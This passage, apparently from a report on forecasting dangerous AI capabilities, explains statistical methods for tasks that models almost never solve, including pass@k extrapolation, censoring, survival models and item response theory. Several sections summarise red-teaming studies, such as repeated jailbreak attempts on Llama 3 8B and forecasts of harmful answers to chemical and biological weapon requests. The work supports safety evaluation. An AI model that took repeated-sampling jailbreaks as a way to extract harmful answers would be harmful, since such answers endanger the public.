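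Where many attempts are practical, repeated sampling can detect the onset of a capability that an ordinary test would miss. On one of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, the three smallest models that Hu and colleagues compared never succeeded. The next three had pass rates of 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81%. With ten attempts each, all six models would most likely have scored zero.

The researchers then tested whether such small pass rates can predict larger ones. They trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, one series on code and the other on code and ordinary text. From the smaller models in each series, they predicted the pass rate of the largest with the curve

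ln *p* = −*c* · *N*^(−α)

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and α are constants. The curve follows from assuming that the model's error on each token of the answer shrinks as a power of *N*, because the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. They fitted the curve either to the average pass rate or to each problem separately.

| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
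|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best of these forecasts was off by 0.05% of the true value, but the same method was off by 19% on Emoji Movie, in which models name a film from a string of emojis. The extrapolations were also short, since the largest model used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as the next largest, which could already do some of each test.

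More sampling did not remove every zero. On three of eight further tasks, which required models to copy unusual patterns from examples, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within the cap of 100,000 attempts per question. On the other five, pass rates accelerated relative to the curve, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of steps can't explain this acceleration, because if each step follows the curve, the whole chain either follows it too or slows down relative to it. They suggested that a large model may contain several mechanisms for the same task and a faster-improving one eventually takes over, but they called their test of this idea superficial.

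Rare successes can also be accidents. The researchers removed nine of the 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film titles were common words. Small models produced these words by chance about as often as large ones did. An evaluator who found one success in 10,000 attempts at a dangerous task would have to read the transcript to rule out a similar accident.

### Predicting many attempts from few

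Researchers can estimate small pass rates with less compute by making a modest number of attempts at many problems and extrapolating. They usually extrapolate pass@*k*, the average chance of solving a problem within *k* attempts. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. But when researchers averaged over whole benchmarks, they often found much slower improvement, in which the negative logarithm of pass@*k* fell only as a power of *k*.

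*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced the difference to the hardest problems. Suppose a model solves 17% of a benchmark's problems on the first attempt. If every problem had a pass rate of 17%, the model would solve 84% of them within ten attempts and nearly all within 100. Now suppose the pass rates vary, with many close to zero, so that the number of problems with a pass rate near *p* is proportional to *p*^(−0.8). The model still solves 17% on the first attempt, but it solves only 43% within ten attempts, 63% within 100 and 77% within 1,000. It solves the easy problems in the first few attempts, and further progress depends on problems it almost never solves.

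The researchers proved that a power law with exponent *b* arises when the density of pass rates near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), and, under mild conditions, only then. This also explained why success rose faster than any power law when attackers repeatedly tried to get Meta's Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests. Every request in the test eventually worked, and there was no tail of very resistant ones.

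Forecasts of pass@*k* therefore depend most on the problems that are most likely to show zero successes. Schaeffer and colleagues handled these problems as a group. With 1,000 attempts per problem, an evaluator can't measure a pass rate below about 0.1% but does know how many problems fall into that range. Their method chooses a distribution of pass rates that puts the same share of problems there. The standard method estimates the exponent by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of *k* and of the negative log success rate. On simulated data, it needed 100 to 10,000 times as much sampling to estimate the exponent as well as their method did.

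Several of the same researchers later found that the grouping method underestimates success at high *k*. In its place, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used the exact counts. They assumed that pass rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The probability of *s* successes in *n* attempts at a problem is then

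P(*s*) = C(*n*, *s*) · B(α + *s*, β + *n* − *s*) / B(α, β)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to arrange *s* successes among *n* attempts, and B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. A count of zero has a probability like any other count, so it needs no special treatment. Once the evaluator has found the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, the forecast is

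pass@*k* = 1 − B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β)

They also changed the sampling so that each new attempt goes to a problem with the fewest successes so far, since it matters little for high *k* whether an easy problem has a pass rate of 25% or 75%.

To test the method, the researchers used records of 10,000 attempts at each problem in benchmarks of competition programming, mathematics and harmful requests. They gave each forecasting method a small part of the records and compared its predictions for 10 to 1,000 attempts with the full results. The new method's predictions were the closest across the models and benchmarks. Predictions from the straight-line fit sometimes exceeded 100%.

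The beta distribution treats every problem as solvable with enough attempts, which matters for dangerous tasks. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half the problems had a pass rate of 30% and the other half were impossible. The true pass@*k* levels off at 50%, but when the evaluator spread a small number of attempts evenly across the problems, the impossible ones looked merely hard, so the forecast was too high. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems largely corrected this. If no attempt succeeds on any problem, the best-fitting distribution shrinks towards a pass rate of zero, and so does the forecast.

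The formula also assumes that every attempt starts afresh, so it does not apply to agents that learn from their failures. It forecasts the results of more attempts by the same model. This could improve the estimate of the current model's pass rate, but forecasting the next model's would still require a trend across models.

### The riskiest prompts

A related method forecasts rare behaviour in a model that millions of people use. Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer, so most of the risk comes from the worst few. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of prompts to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful answer.

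The researchers measured the probability *p* that the model would produce the unwanted output for each test prompt. They kept the ten highest probabilities and converted each to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples, suggests that in the upper tail this score is roughly linear in the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect in a larger set of prompts. On this line, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

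For example, suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. Its negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

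In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, as in likelihood scoring. This let them measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling. They also ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

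The method needs ten prompts with probabilities above zero. It also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, and attackers who adapt to the model could easily make that false. Some of the models in the misuse tests were trained to refuse such requests, and a rare harmful answer from one of them may reflect a lapse in refusal by a model that already has the knowledge. A model that fails because it lacks the knowledge may have no tail of successful prompts to extrapolate.

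### Values below a detection limit

Scientists in other fields have long had to analyse quantities too small for their instruments to measure. If a blood test can't detect a substance below some concentration, a blank result shows only that the true concentration is lower than that. Statisticians call such a result a censored observation, and the Tobit model is a standard way to analyse data that include them.

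The model assumes that each measurement has an underlying value *z* that depends on a known quantity *x*, such as a date or a dose, plus random error:

*z*ᵢ = *a* + *b* · *x*ᵢ + εᵢ

The errors ε follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If *z* is above the detection limit *L*, the instrument shows it. Otherwise it shows only *L*. To estimate *a*, *b* and σ, the analyst looks for the values that make the whole set of readings most probable. Zens and Steel (2025), in *Scalable Variable Selection and Model Averaging for Latent Regression Models*, write the log-likelihood as two sums:

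Σ [−½ ln(2πσ²) − (*y*ᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σ²)], over the readings above the limit, plus

Σ ln Φ((*L* − μᵢ) / σ), over the censored readings

Here *y*ᵢ is the reading, μᵢ = *a* + *b* · *x*ᵢ is its predicted value, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. A visible reading counts against a trend line in proportion to its squared distance from the line. A censored reading contributes only the probability that the value falls below the limit. That probability is 84% if the line passes one standard deviation below the limit at that point, and 16% if it passes one standard deviation above.

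An evaluator who records a score of 0 out of 10 has observed the count exactly. The probability of that count is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls smoothly as the pass rate *p* rises. Ten failures in a row happen 90% of the time at a pass rate of 1%, 35% of the time at 10%, and 11% of the time at 20%. Treating the score as a censored pass rate, known only to lie below the detection limit of 26%, discards this information because it makes all three pass rates fit equally well. It also rules out a pass rate of 30%, which would still produce ten failures 3% of the time.

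An analyst who knows that all *n* attempts failed should use the likelihood (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. A pass rate is truly censored when a developer publishes only that it was "below 1%", without the number of attempts or successes.

### Runs that end before the task does

Censoring also arises within a single run, because evaluators stop agents that have used up their budget of tokens or steps. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) describes this in terms of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. *T* is the point at which the run's outcome would be settled, and *C* is the point at which the budget runs out. The evaluator observes whichever comes first and knows which it was. If *C* comes first, nobody knows whether the agent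 would eventually have succeeded.

A simple survival model assumes that an agent succeeds at a constant rate λ per million tokens until its first success. A run that succeeds after *t* million tokens contributes λ*e*^(−λ*t*) to the likelihood, and a run that stops without success after *c* million contributes *e*^(−λ*c*). The value of λ that maximizes the likelihood is the number of successes divided by the total tokens used, in millions. In a hypothetical set of ten runs with a budget of 100 million tokens each, three succeed after 40, 60 and 80 million and the other seven run out. The runs use 880 million tokens in total, so the estimate of λ is 3/880. The model then gives a 29% chance of success within 100 million tokens, close to the observed 3 in 10, and a 49% chance within 200 million.

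If all ten runs had used their full budgets without success, the pass rate at 100 million tokens would be below 26% with 95% confidence. Under the same assumption of a constant rate, the upper limit at 200 million tokens would be 45%. That assumption is often doubtful, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed command may never succeed, while one that is still making progress might need only a little longer. AISI's tests on its simulated networks, described in a later section, give some idea of how much a larger budget can help.

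A run that uses up its budget of 100 million tokens without succeeding counts as a failure if the question is whether the model can succeed within that budget. If the question is whether the model could succeed eventually, the run is censored, meaning that it stopped before the outcome was known. Raghu and colleagues show that scoring every stopped run as a failure changes the quantity a forecaster should predict, from the chance of eventual success to the chance of success before the stop.

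If the server crashes 10 million tokens into a 100-million-token run, the agent has used only a tenth of its budget, so counting the run as a failure makes the model look weaker than it is. If two of ten runs crash this way and the other eight fail, excluding the crashes raises the upper bound on the pass rate from 26% to 31%. A survival model can also use the tokens from before each crash. But if the agent caused the crash, for instance by shutting down a machine it needed, the run counts as a failure.

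All this assumes that the reason for stopping a run did not depend on how it was going. A fixed budget usually meets this condition, but a rule that ends runs when they look hopeless does not, because the stopped runs would have been less likely to succeed than the others. Crashes can also break the assumption if agents crash more often on harder tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, which reanalyses runs published by the research organisation METR, excludes runs marked with fatal errors and warns that the data cannot show whether excluding them is safe. When these runs were kept, the number of leading models that supported the paper's main result fell from five of five to four of five in one dataset and stayed at nine of ten in the other.

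The same paper applies survival analysis to the dispute over whether agents' failure rates decline during a task. It measures progress through a run in the time a person would need instead of tokens, and the event that ends the run is failure instead of success. Success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot settle the question, as the first section explained, but repeated runs of the same task can help. At a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, and so does requiring two runs of the original task to both succeed. The two changes have the same effect on every task, easy or hard, so they also have the same effect on a mixture of tasks if the mixture is the same at every length.

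If failure rates declined during a task, requiring two successes would be equivalent to more than doubling the task's length. For the leading models in METR's two data releases, it was typically equivalent to making tasks only 1.3 or 1.4 times as long. Under a long list of assumptions, this is evidence against declining failure rates, but the result disappeared in the newer release when the analysis used only tasks on which people had been timed. The result could also mean that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

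### Five generations of one model

The choice of method for handling zeros can change a forecast completely. Imagine that five generations of a model each make ten attempts at the same task and succeed 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 times. A forecaster assumes that the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a constant factor from each generation *g* to the next:

ln(*p*(*g*) / (1 − *p*(*g*))) = *a* + *b* · *g*

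The first method drops the three zeros and draws a line through the log odds of the other two scores. The second replaces each zero with 13%, which is half the detection limit, and fits a line to all five scores. The third finds the *a* and *b* that make the observed counts most probable, with each zero contributing a factor of (1 − *p*)^10 to that probability.

| Treatment of the zeros | Growth in the odds per generation | Forecast for the sixth generation |
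|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 6.0 times | 80% |
| Replace them with half the detection limit | 1.3 times | 30% |
| Use the exact likelihood | 8.5 times | 86% |

Replacing the zeros distorts the forecast most. The substituted value of 13% is higher than the 10% that the fourth model scored, so the models seem to get worse before they get better. The forecast for the sixth model is also lower than the 40% that the fifth scored. Some analysts would take the detection limit to be the smallest score above zero, one success in ten, and fill in half of that, 5%. This raises the forecast to only 37%.

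Dropping the zeros happens to give nearly the same forecast as the exact likelihood here, but it is a poor general rule because it keeps a weak model's score only when the model was lucky. A model with a pass rate of 2% usually scores zero and is left out of the data, and when it does succeed, it appears with a score of at least 10%. Dropping the zeros also leaves only one point after the fourth generation, which is too few to fit a line.

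The exact likelihood makes the best use of the data, but there is so little data that the forecast of an 86% pass rate for the sixth model is very uncertain. With 95% confidence, the odds of passing could be growing by a factor of 2 to about 160 per generation, and the sixth model's pass rate could be anywhere from 33% to over 99%.

The method would have given even less warning one generation earlier. The first four models had produced one success in 40 attempts, and it came from the newest model. If all four had the same pass rate, the newest model would have produced that success one time in four, so the data were compatible with no progress. But the best fit was an infinitely steep curve, with pass rates of exactly zero for the first three models and 10% for the fourth. A forecaster could not have told from these data whether the fifth model would score 10% or 90%.

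More attempts could have revealed the capability earlier. On the fitted curve, the third model had a pass rate of about 1%, so 300 attempts would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one success, one generation before ten attempts produced the first. The second model's pass rate was about 0.12%, so the same chance would have required roughly 2,500 attempts. When the odds of success grow 8.5 times per generation, each extra generation of warning requires about 8.5 times as many attempts.

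### When every model scores zero

If all five models had scored zero, no choice of method could have produced a trend from the scores. With the same curve as before, the likelihood of 50 failures is

𝓛(*a*, *b*) = (1 − *p*(1))^10 · (1 − *p*(2))^10 · … · (1 − *p*(5))^10

For any slope *b*, whether rising, flat or falling, lowering *a* moves every pass rate towards zero, and so moves every factor and their product towards one. A likelihood can't exceed one, so every slope can come arbitrarily close to a perfect fit, and the data give no reason to prefer one slope to another. This is true for any number of attempts. Even ten thousand failures per model would only push the possible pass rates lower and leave the slope undetermined.

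Two hypothetical histories illustrate this. In the first, the pass rate is one in 10 million for the first model and grows tenfold with each generation. In the second, it stays at one in 10,000. The probability of 50 failures in 50 attempts is about 99% in both, but the pass rate reaches 10% only in the first history, two generations after the fifth model.

Bayesian statistics has the same problem. An analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to each possible value of the unknowns, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a posterior, the updated set of weights. Analysts who want to assume as little as possible often use an improper prior, whose weights are spread over an infinite range and have no finite total. The posterior then makes sense only if multiplying by the likelihood makes the total finite.

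Zens and Steel worked out when this happens for the Tobit model. Their prior is improper for the intercept *a* and the error variance σ², and gives the slope *b* a normal distribution centred on zero. They proved that the posterior exists if and only if at least two observations are uncensored, provided that the explanatory variables do not duplicate one another. One uncensored observation can fix the general level, but a second is needed to estimate how much the values scatter. After that, any number of censored observations can refine the result. For a related model of counts, they proved that the posterior exists only if at least two counts are above zero.

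For pass-or-fail data, they cite a similar result for the probit model, which closely resembles the logistic curve. Its posterior exists as long as the outcomes are not all the same. If every outcome is a failure, the likelihood stays close to one however far *a* falls, so a flat prior on *a* gives infinite weight to ever smaller pass rates.

These conditions are minimum requirements. A single success among 40 attempts meets the probit model's condition, but as the four-generation example showed, it provides very little information about the slope, so the posterior for the slope would stay close to the prior.

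A forecaster can always get an answer from all-zero data by choosing a proper prior, one with a finite total. Suppose experience with similar tasks justified the assumption that the odds of success grow exactly tenfold per generation. If five successive models each failed all ten attempts, the fifth model's pass rate would be below 23% and the sixth's below 75%, with 95% confidence. But the data put no lower limit above zero on either rate. The fifth model's pass rate could be one in a million, in which case the sixth would still almost certainly score zero. Even with a known growth rate, the zeros limit how soon success could arrive but not how late.

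The alternative is to add a covariate, a second measurement that varies even when the pass rate is zero. Hu and colleagues did this for problems that their smaller models almost never solved. They measured each model's loss on the correct answer, which is higher when the model gives that answer a lower probability, and predicted that loss for the largest model. They then converted the predicted loss into a pass rate using the relationship between the two on easier problems, where both could be measured. They note that problems with the same loss can have quite different pass rates, so the conversion works only on average.

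A covariate can't fully replace successes. If every outcome is zero, the data can't determine the covariate's coefficient, for the same reason they couldn't determine the slope. Hu and colleagues could estimate the relationship only because their models had solved other problems, and they had to assume that it stayed the same on the harder ones.

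## The view that easier tasks can stand in for unsolved ones

Hu and colleagues forecast performance on problems that their models almost never solved by using a relationship from problems that the models did solve. Some researchers would base the whole forecast on easier tasks. Two AI models that both fail a 20-hour attack on a network may perform very differently on tasks that take a person ten minutes or an hour. On this view, evaluators should measure ability on the easier tasks, track it from one model to the next, and forecast when it will reach the level that the hard task requires.

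Forecasting from easier tasks requires a set of tasks of graded difficulty, with enough of them near each model's level, and an estimate of the unsolved task's difficulty on the same scale. Evaluators can measure a model's ability quite precisely, but they can't work out a task's difficulty from the results when every model fails it, so they have to estimate it another way.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

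The usual tool is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. AI models take the place of the students, and tasks take the place of the questions, or items. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model succeeds at a task is

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model's ability is θ. The task's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model succeeds half the time. Its discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the pass rate rises around that point. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by *e*^*a*. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every task the same discrimination.

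Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that make the table of successes and failures most probable. θ and *b* affect the pass rate only through their difference, so the zero point is arbitrary, and researchers often place it at the average ability. Once the software has estimated the tasks' difficulties, it can place models that attempted different tasks on the same ability scale. Evaluators can therefore retire tasks that have become too easy and add harder ones without interrupting the trend in measured ability.

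A task is most useful for measuring a model when the outcome is uncertain. If a model almost always fails, one more failure says little about its ability. Fisher information expresses this as a number:

*I* = *a*² · *P* · (1 − *P*)

The information from one attempt is highest at a pass rate of 50%, where it equals *a*²/4. Information adds across independent attempts, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information.

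### A forecast when the difficulty is known

Suppose a dangerous task has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 4, and the newest model has an ability of 0. The model's pass rate is σ(−6), or 0.25%, and one attempt gives only about 1/100 of the maximum information the task could give about ability. An evaluator who made one attempt at each of 40 such tasks would estimate the model's ability with a standard error of about 2.1. With 40 equally discriminating tasks of difficulty 0, the standard error would be about 0.2.

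If ability rises by one unit a year, results on the easier tasks give the model's ability to within about five months of progress either way, at 95% confidence, and results on the hard ones only to within about four years. The table shows how the model would score on the dangerous task over that time.

| Year | Ability | Pass rate | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts | Share of maximum information |
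|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1% | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.7% | 38% | 18% |
| 3 | 3 | 18% | 87% | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |

A first success in ten attempts becomes more likely than not when the pass rate reaches 6.7%, after about 2.2 years. The pass rate reaches 26%, the detection limit for ten attempts, after 3.3 years, and 50% after four. A forecaster who knew the task's difficulty could therefore warn of the first success more than two years ahead, at a time when the task's scores were almost certain to be zero.

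The forecast depends heavily on the difficulty estimate. If the true difficulty is 3 or 5 instead of 4, both the first success and the 50% date move by a year. Discrimination also affects the date of the first success, but the 50% date stays at year 4. With a discrimination of 0.75, at least one success in ten attempts would become more likely than not after six months. With a discrimination of 3, that would take 3.1 years.

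Forecasters can't safely assume a typical discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each one. Knowing a task's difficulty does not help much in estimating its discrimination. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks inside a game engine, reports almost no relationship between pass rate and discrimination among its 22 tasks of middling difficulty.

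### Why failures alone can't fix the difficulty

Suppose a model with an ability of 0 fails the dangerous task ten times. If the discrimination is 1.5, the probability of ten failures is 62% at a difficulty of 2, 90% at 3, 98% at 4 and 99.9% at 6. Raising the difficulty always makes the failures more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate (the difficulty that makes them most probable) is infinite. It is also infinite if many models of different abilities all fail. Difficulties of 3 and 6 fit these ten failures almost equally well, although they imply dates three years apart for reaching a 50% success rate.

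The failures set a lower limit on the task's difficulty, but no number of them can set an upper limit. Ten failures without a pass put the pass rate below 26% with 95% confidence, which means a difficulty above 0.7. Three hundred would put the difficulty above 3.1.

Current benchmarks still contain tasks that no tested agent has solved. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI agents on finding and repairing security flaws in 250 software projects, with four attempts at each. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of its attempts, but 20 of the 250 tasks were not solved by any agent.

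Researchers commonly drop unsolved tasks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a team that includes two researchers at AISI, collected answers from 192 AI models to 5,255 test prompts. They removed prompts without usable answers and prompts on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067. They explain that prompts with identical results can't help distinguish between models and would have no finite difficulty estimate. Removing them was sensible because the team wanted to compare existing models' safety behaviour with fewer prompts. In a forecast of dangerous capabilities, the same rule would remove the task being forecast, because every current model scores zero on it.

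Others assign unsolved tasks an arbitrary finite value. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, gave twelve commercial models 3,773 multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry. Each question had four options, so their formula has a floor of 25%:

*P* = 0.25 + 0.75 · σ(θ − *b*)

They calculate each question's difficulty from *p*, the share of models that answered it correctly:

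*b* = ln((1 − *p*) / (*p* − 0.25))

This formula gives no finite answer for a share of 25% or less. Jin and colleagues therefore replace any such share with 25.1%, which gives a difficulty of 6.6. That figure depends almost entirely on the choice of 25.1%. Using 26% would have given a difficulty of 4.3, and using 25.01% would have given 8.9.

The rule also creates a wide gap between similar questions. If four of the twelve models answer a question correctly, its difficulty is 2.1. If only three do, it is 6.6, the same as if none do. This seems to do little harm to Jin and colleagues' comparison of existing models, since the ranking barely changed when they left out one model at a time and recalculated the difficulties. But a forecast of when models will answer the hardest questions would depend directly on the arbitrary value of 6.6.

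A third option is to use a prior, which helps when the data determine a parameter poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 most discriminating prompts in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half without priors, compared with 68% with priors.

For an unsolved task, however, the estimated difficulty depends largely on the prior. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 0. After the ten failures above, the most probable difficulty is 1.5 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 2.2 if it is 2, and 2.9 if it is 4. Such priors pull the estimate towards the average task, so the forecast will probably be too early if evaluators designed the task to be much harder than the rest of the ladder.

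Some unsolved tasks are impossible because they contain a mistake. *OpenGameEval* ran a reference solution for every task, read the definition of every check that no model passed, and dropped four tasks after these and other screens. Refusals can also make a task look harder than it is. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the model's provider blocks the request, for instance because of a safety filter. In both cases, a difficulty estimate would measure something other than the skill the task requires.

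### Human working time

The best-known way around the problem is to take difficulty from people instead of AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, did this at METR. They assumed that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs to complete it:

*P* = σ(β · (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β measures how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the two-parameter IRT model, with ln *h* as ability and ln *t* as difficulty, except that each agent, rather than each task, has its own slope. An unsolved task gets a finite difficulty once someone has timed a person doing it.

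The researchers used 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people between one second and 30 hours. They ran each agent about eight times on each task. The logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. The time horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. Later sections cover disputes over the curve's shape and whether the trend will last.

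For an agent with a two-hour horizon, a 20-hour task is 3.3 doublings away. At 207 days per doubling, the agent's successors would reach a 50% success rate on 20-hour tasks after about 23 months. Some successes should come much earlier. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. A ratio of five implies a β of about 0.86. The agent with the two-hour horizon would already succeed at 20-hour tasks 12% of the time with that β.

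That 12% is an average over many tasks, and a single dangerous task may differ greatly from it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent based on GPT-5 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

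A forecast of the first success depends heavily on how pass rates vary between tasks. If every 20-hour task had a pass rate of 12%, ten attempts at any one of them would produce at least one success 72% of the time. If the agent could reliably do 12% of these tasks and never do the others, ten attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one. The GPT-5 results suggest something in between. The time a task takes humans is therefore a much better predictor of when models will start to complete tasks of that length than of when they will complete one particular task.

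The 83% figure is also high partly because the tasks vary so much in length. When some take seconds and others take a working day, time separates the easy from the hard very well. But time can't help evaluators predict which of several 20-hour attacks a model will complete first, because they would all get the same difficulty rating.

The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. Kwa and colleagues estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no timed human attempts. For the others, they averaged only the successful attempts. People often failed the longest tasks, and those who succeeded were probably faster than average, so the researchers think the averages for these tasks may be too low.

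Forecasts also depend on whose time evaluators measure. On a few real problems from METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the contractors' times better predicted the AI agents' results. For one problem, the maintainers needed less than five minutes to write simple comments in ten files, yet the agents failed in all 30 attempts. At 207 days per doubling, choosing the wrong group of people would move a forecast by 16 to 28 months.

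The tasks must also include some hard enough to measure the strongest models, because an agent that completes nearly all of them is as difficult to place as one that fails nearly all of them. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### First solve times in hacking contests

Timing experts for days is expensive, but hacking contests produce solve times as a by-product. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 "capture the flag" challenges from four contests and recorded how long the first human team took to solve each. These first solve times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes.

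The researchers tested eight AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. First solve time separated solved from unsolved challenges well. Between them, the models solved 73% of the challenges with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, but none with longer times without help. When the researchers split challenges into smaller questions asked one at a time, GPT-4o finished one with a first solve time of 52 minutes. In another experiment, with different tools and three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished one with a time of 2 hours 3 minutes.

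These results date from 2024, and current agents are far stronger, but the results still show what evidence a forecaster would have had at the time. The hardest challenge took the first team 136 times as long as the hardest one that any model had solved unaided, or about seven doublings. The contest times placed that challenge on the scale, but no model had solved any challenge in between, so nobody could check whether an extra doubling in first solve time mattered as much to a model at ten hours as at ten minutes.

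First solve time also differs from METR's human time because it is the fastest team's time in a contest, while METR averages the times of successful individuals. The fastest time depends on how many teams entered, how good they were, and which challenges they attempted first. Zhang and colleagues warn that the 52-minute challenge is hard to compare with the others because it came from a different contest. A forecaster would need to convert one kind of time into the other before combining contest times with METR's trend.

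### Converting estimated difficulty to human time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, connected the IRT scale to human time. They fitted the two-parameter IRT model jointly to the results of many AI models on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, including Cybench. They then compared the estimated difficulties of METR's tasks with the human times. Epoch AI has built a similar joint scale for whole benchmarks, which a later section describes.

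The logarithm of the time humans took rose roughly linearly with estimated difficulty, and the linear fit explained 81% of the variation. Tasks took humans about 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty. This is good evidence that human time and AI models' success reflect much the same difficulty, at least across METR's very wide range of tasks.

The researchers used the line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed. They checked it on Cybench, where 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded first solve time, but the estimates explained only 45% of the variation. A twofold error corresponds to about six months of progress, because Liu and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled roughly every six months.

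The analysis excludes the Cybench challenges that no model had solved because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable. It estimates how long a task takes humans from AI results, which requires that some model has succeeded. A forecaster with an unsolved task must do the reverse and predict its difficulty from the time humans take.

Reading the same line backwards, to predict difficulty from time, exaggerates the differences in difficulty, because the line was fitted to predict time and human times are partly noise. Read this way, the line implies that a task that takes people ten times as long is 2.8 units harder. The best prediction of difficulty from time, using the same 81%, would be about 2.3 units. If ability rose by one unit a year, the two estimates of when AI could do the longer task would differ by half a year.

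BRIDGE also discards information that matters for early warning. For METR's tasks, it counts a model as successful only if the model succeeded in at least half of its attempts, so a model that completed a task in three attempts out of eight counts as having failed. This is reasonable for estimating the difficulty of mid-range tasks, but a forecaster would want to keep those three successes, since rare successes are often the first sign that models are becoming able to do a task.

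Liu and colleagues also asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate from task descriptions how long each task would take a human. This takes little effort and can be done for unsolved tasks. On Cybench, both models ranked the hacking challenges roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were too close together to separate the longer repairs well. A forecaster who relied on such estimates for a hacking task would therefore tend to expect the capability too late.

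### Judging difficulty from the task itself

The remaining methods predict difficulty from the contents of a task, without timing anyone. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a subject, or understanding what other people believe. Each rubric has levels from 0 to "5 or above", with example questions for each. A language model uses the rubrics to rate new questions. A puzzle about where a character will look for a hidden object might get level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

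These levels do not depend on how other AI models perform, so a question that every model fails can still get a level on every rubric. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models on them. For each model, they trained a program to predict its success on a question from the question's levels on the 18 rubrics and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess.

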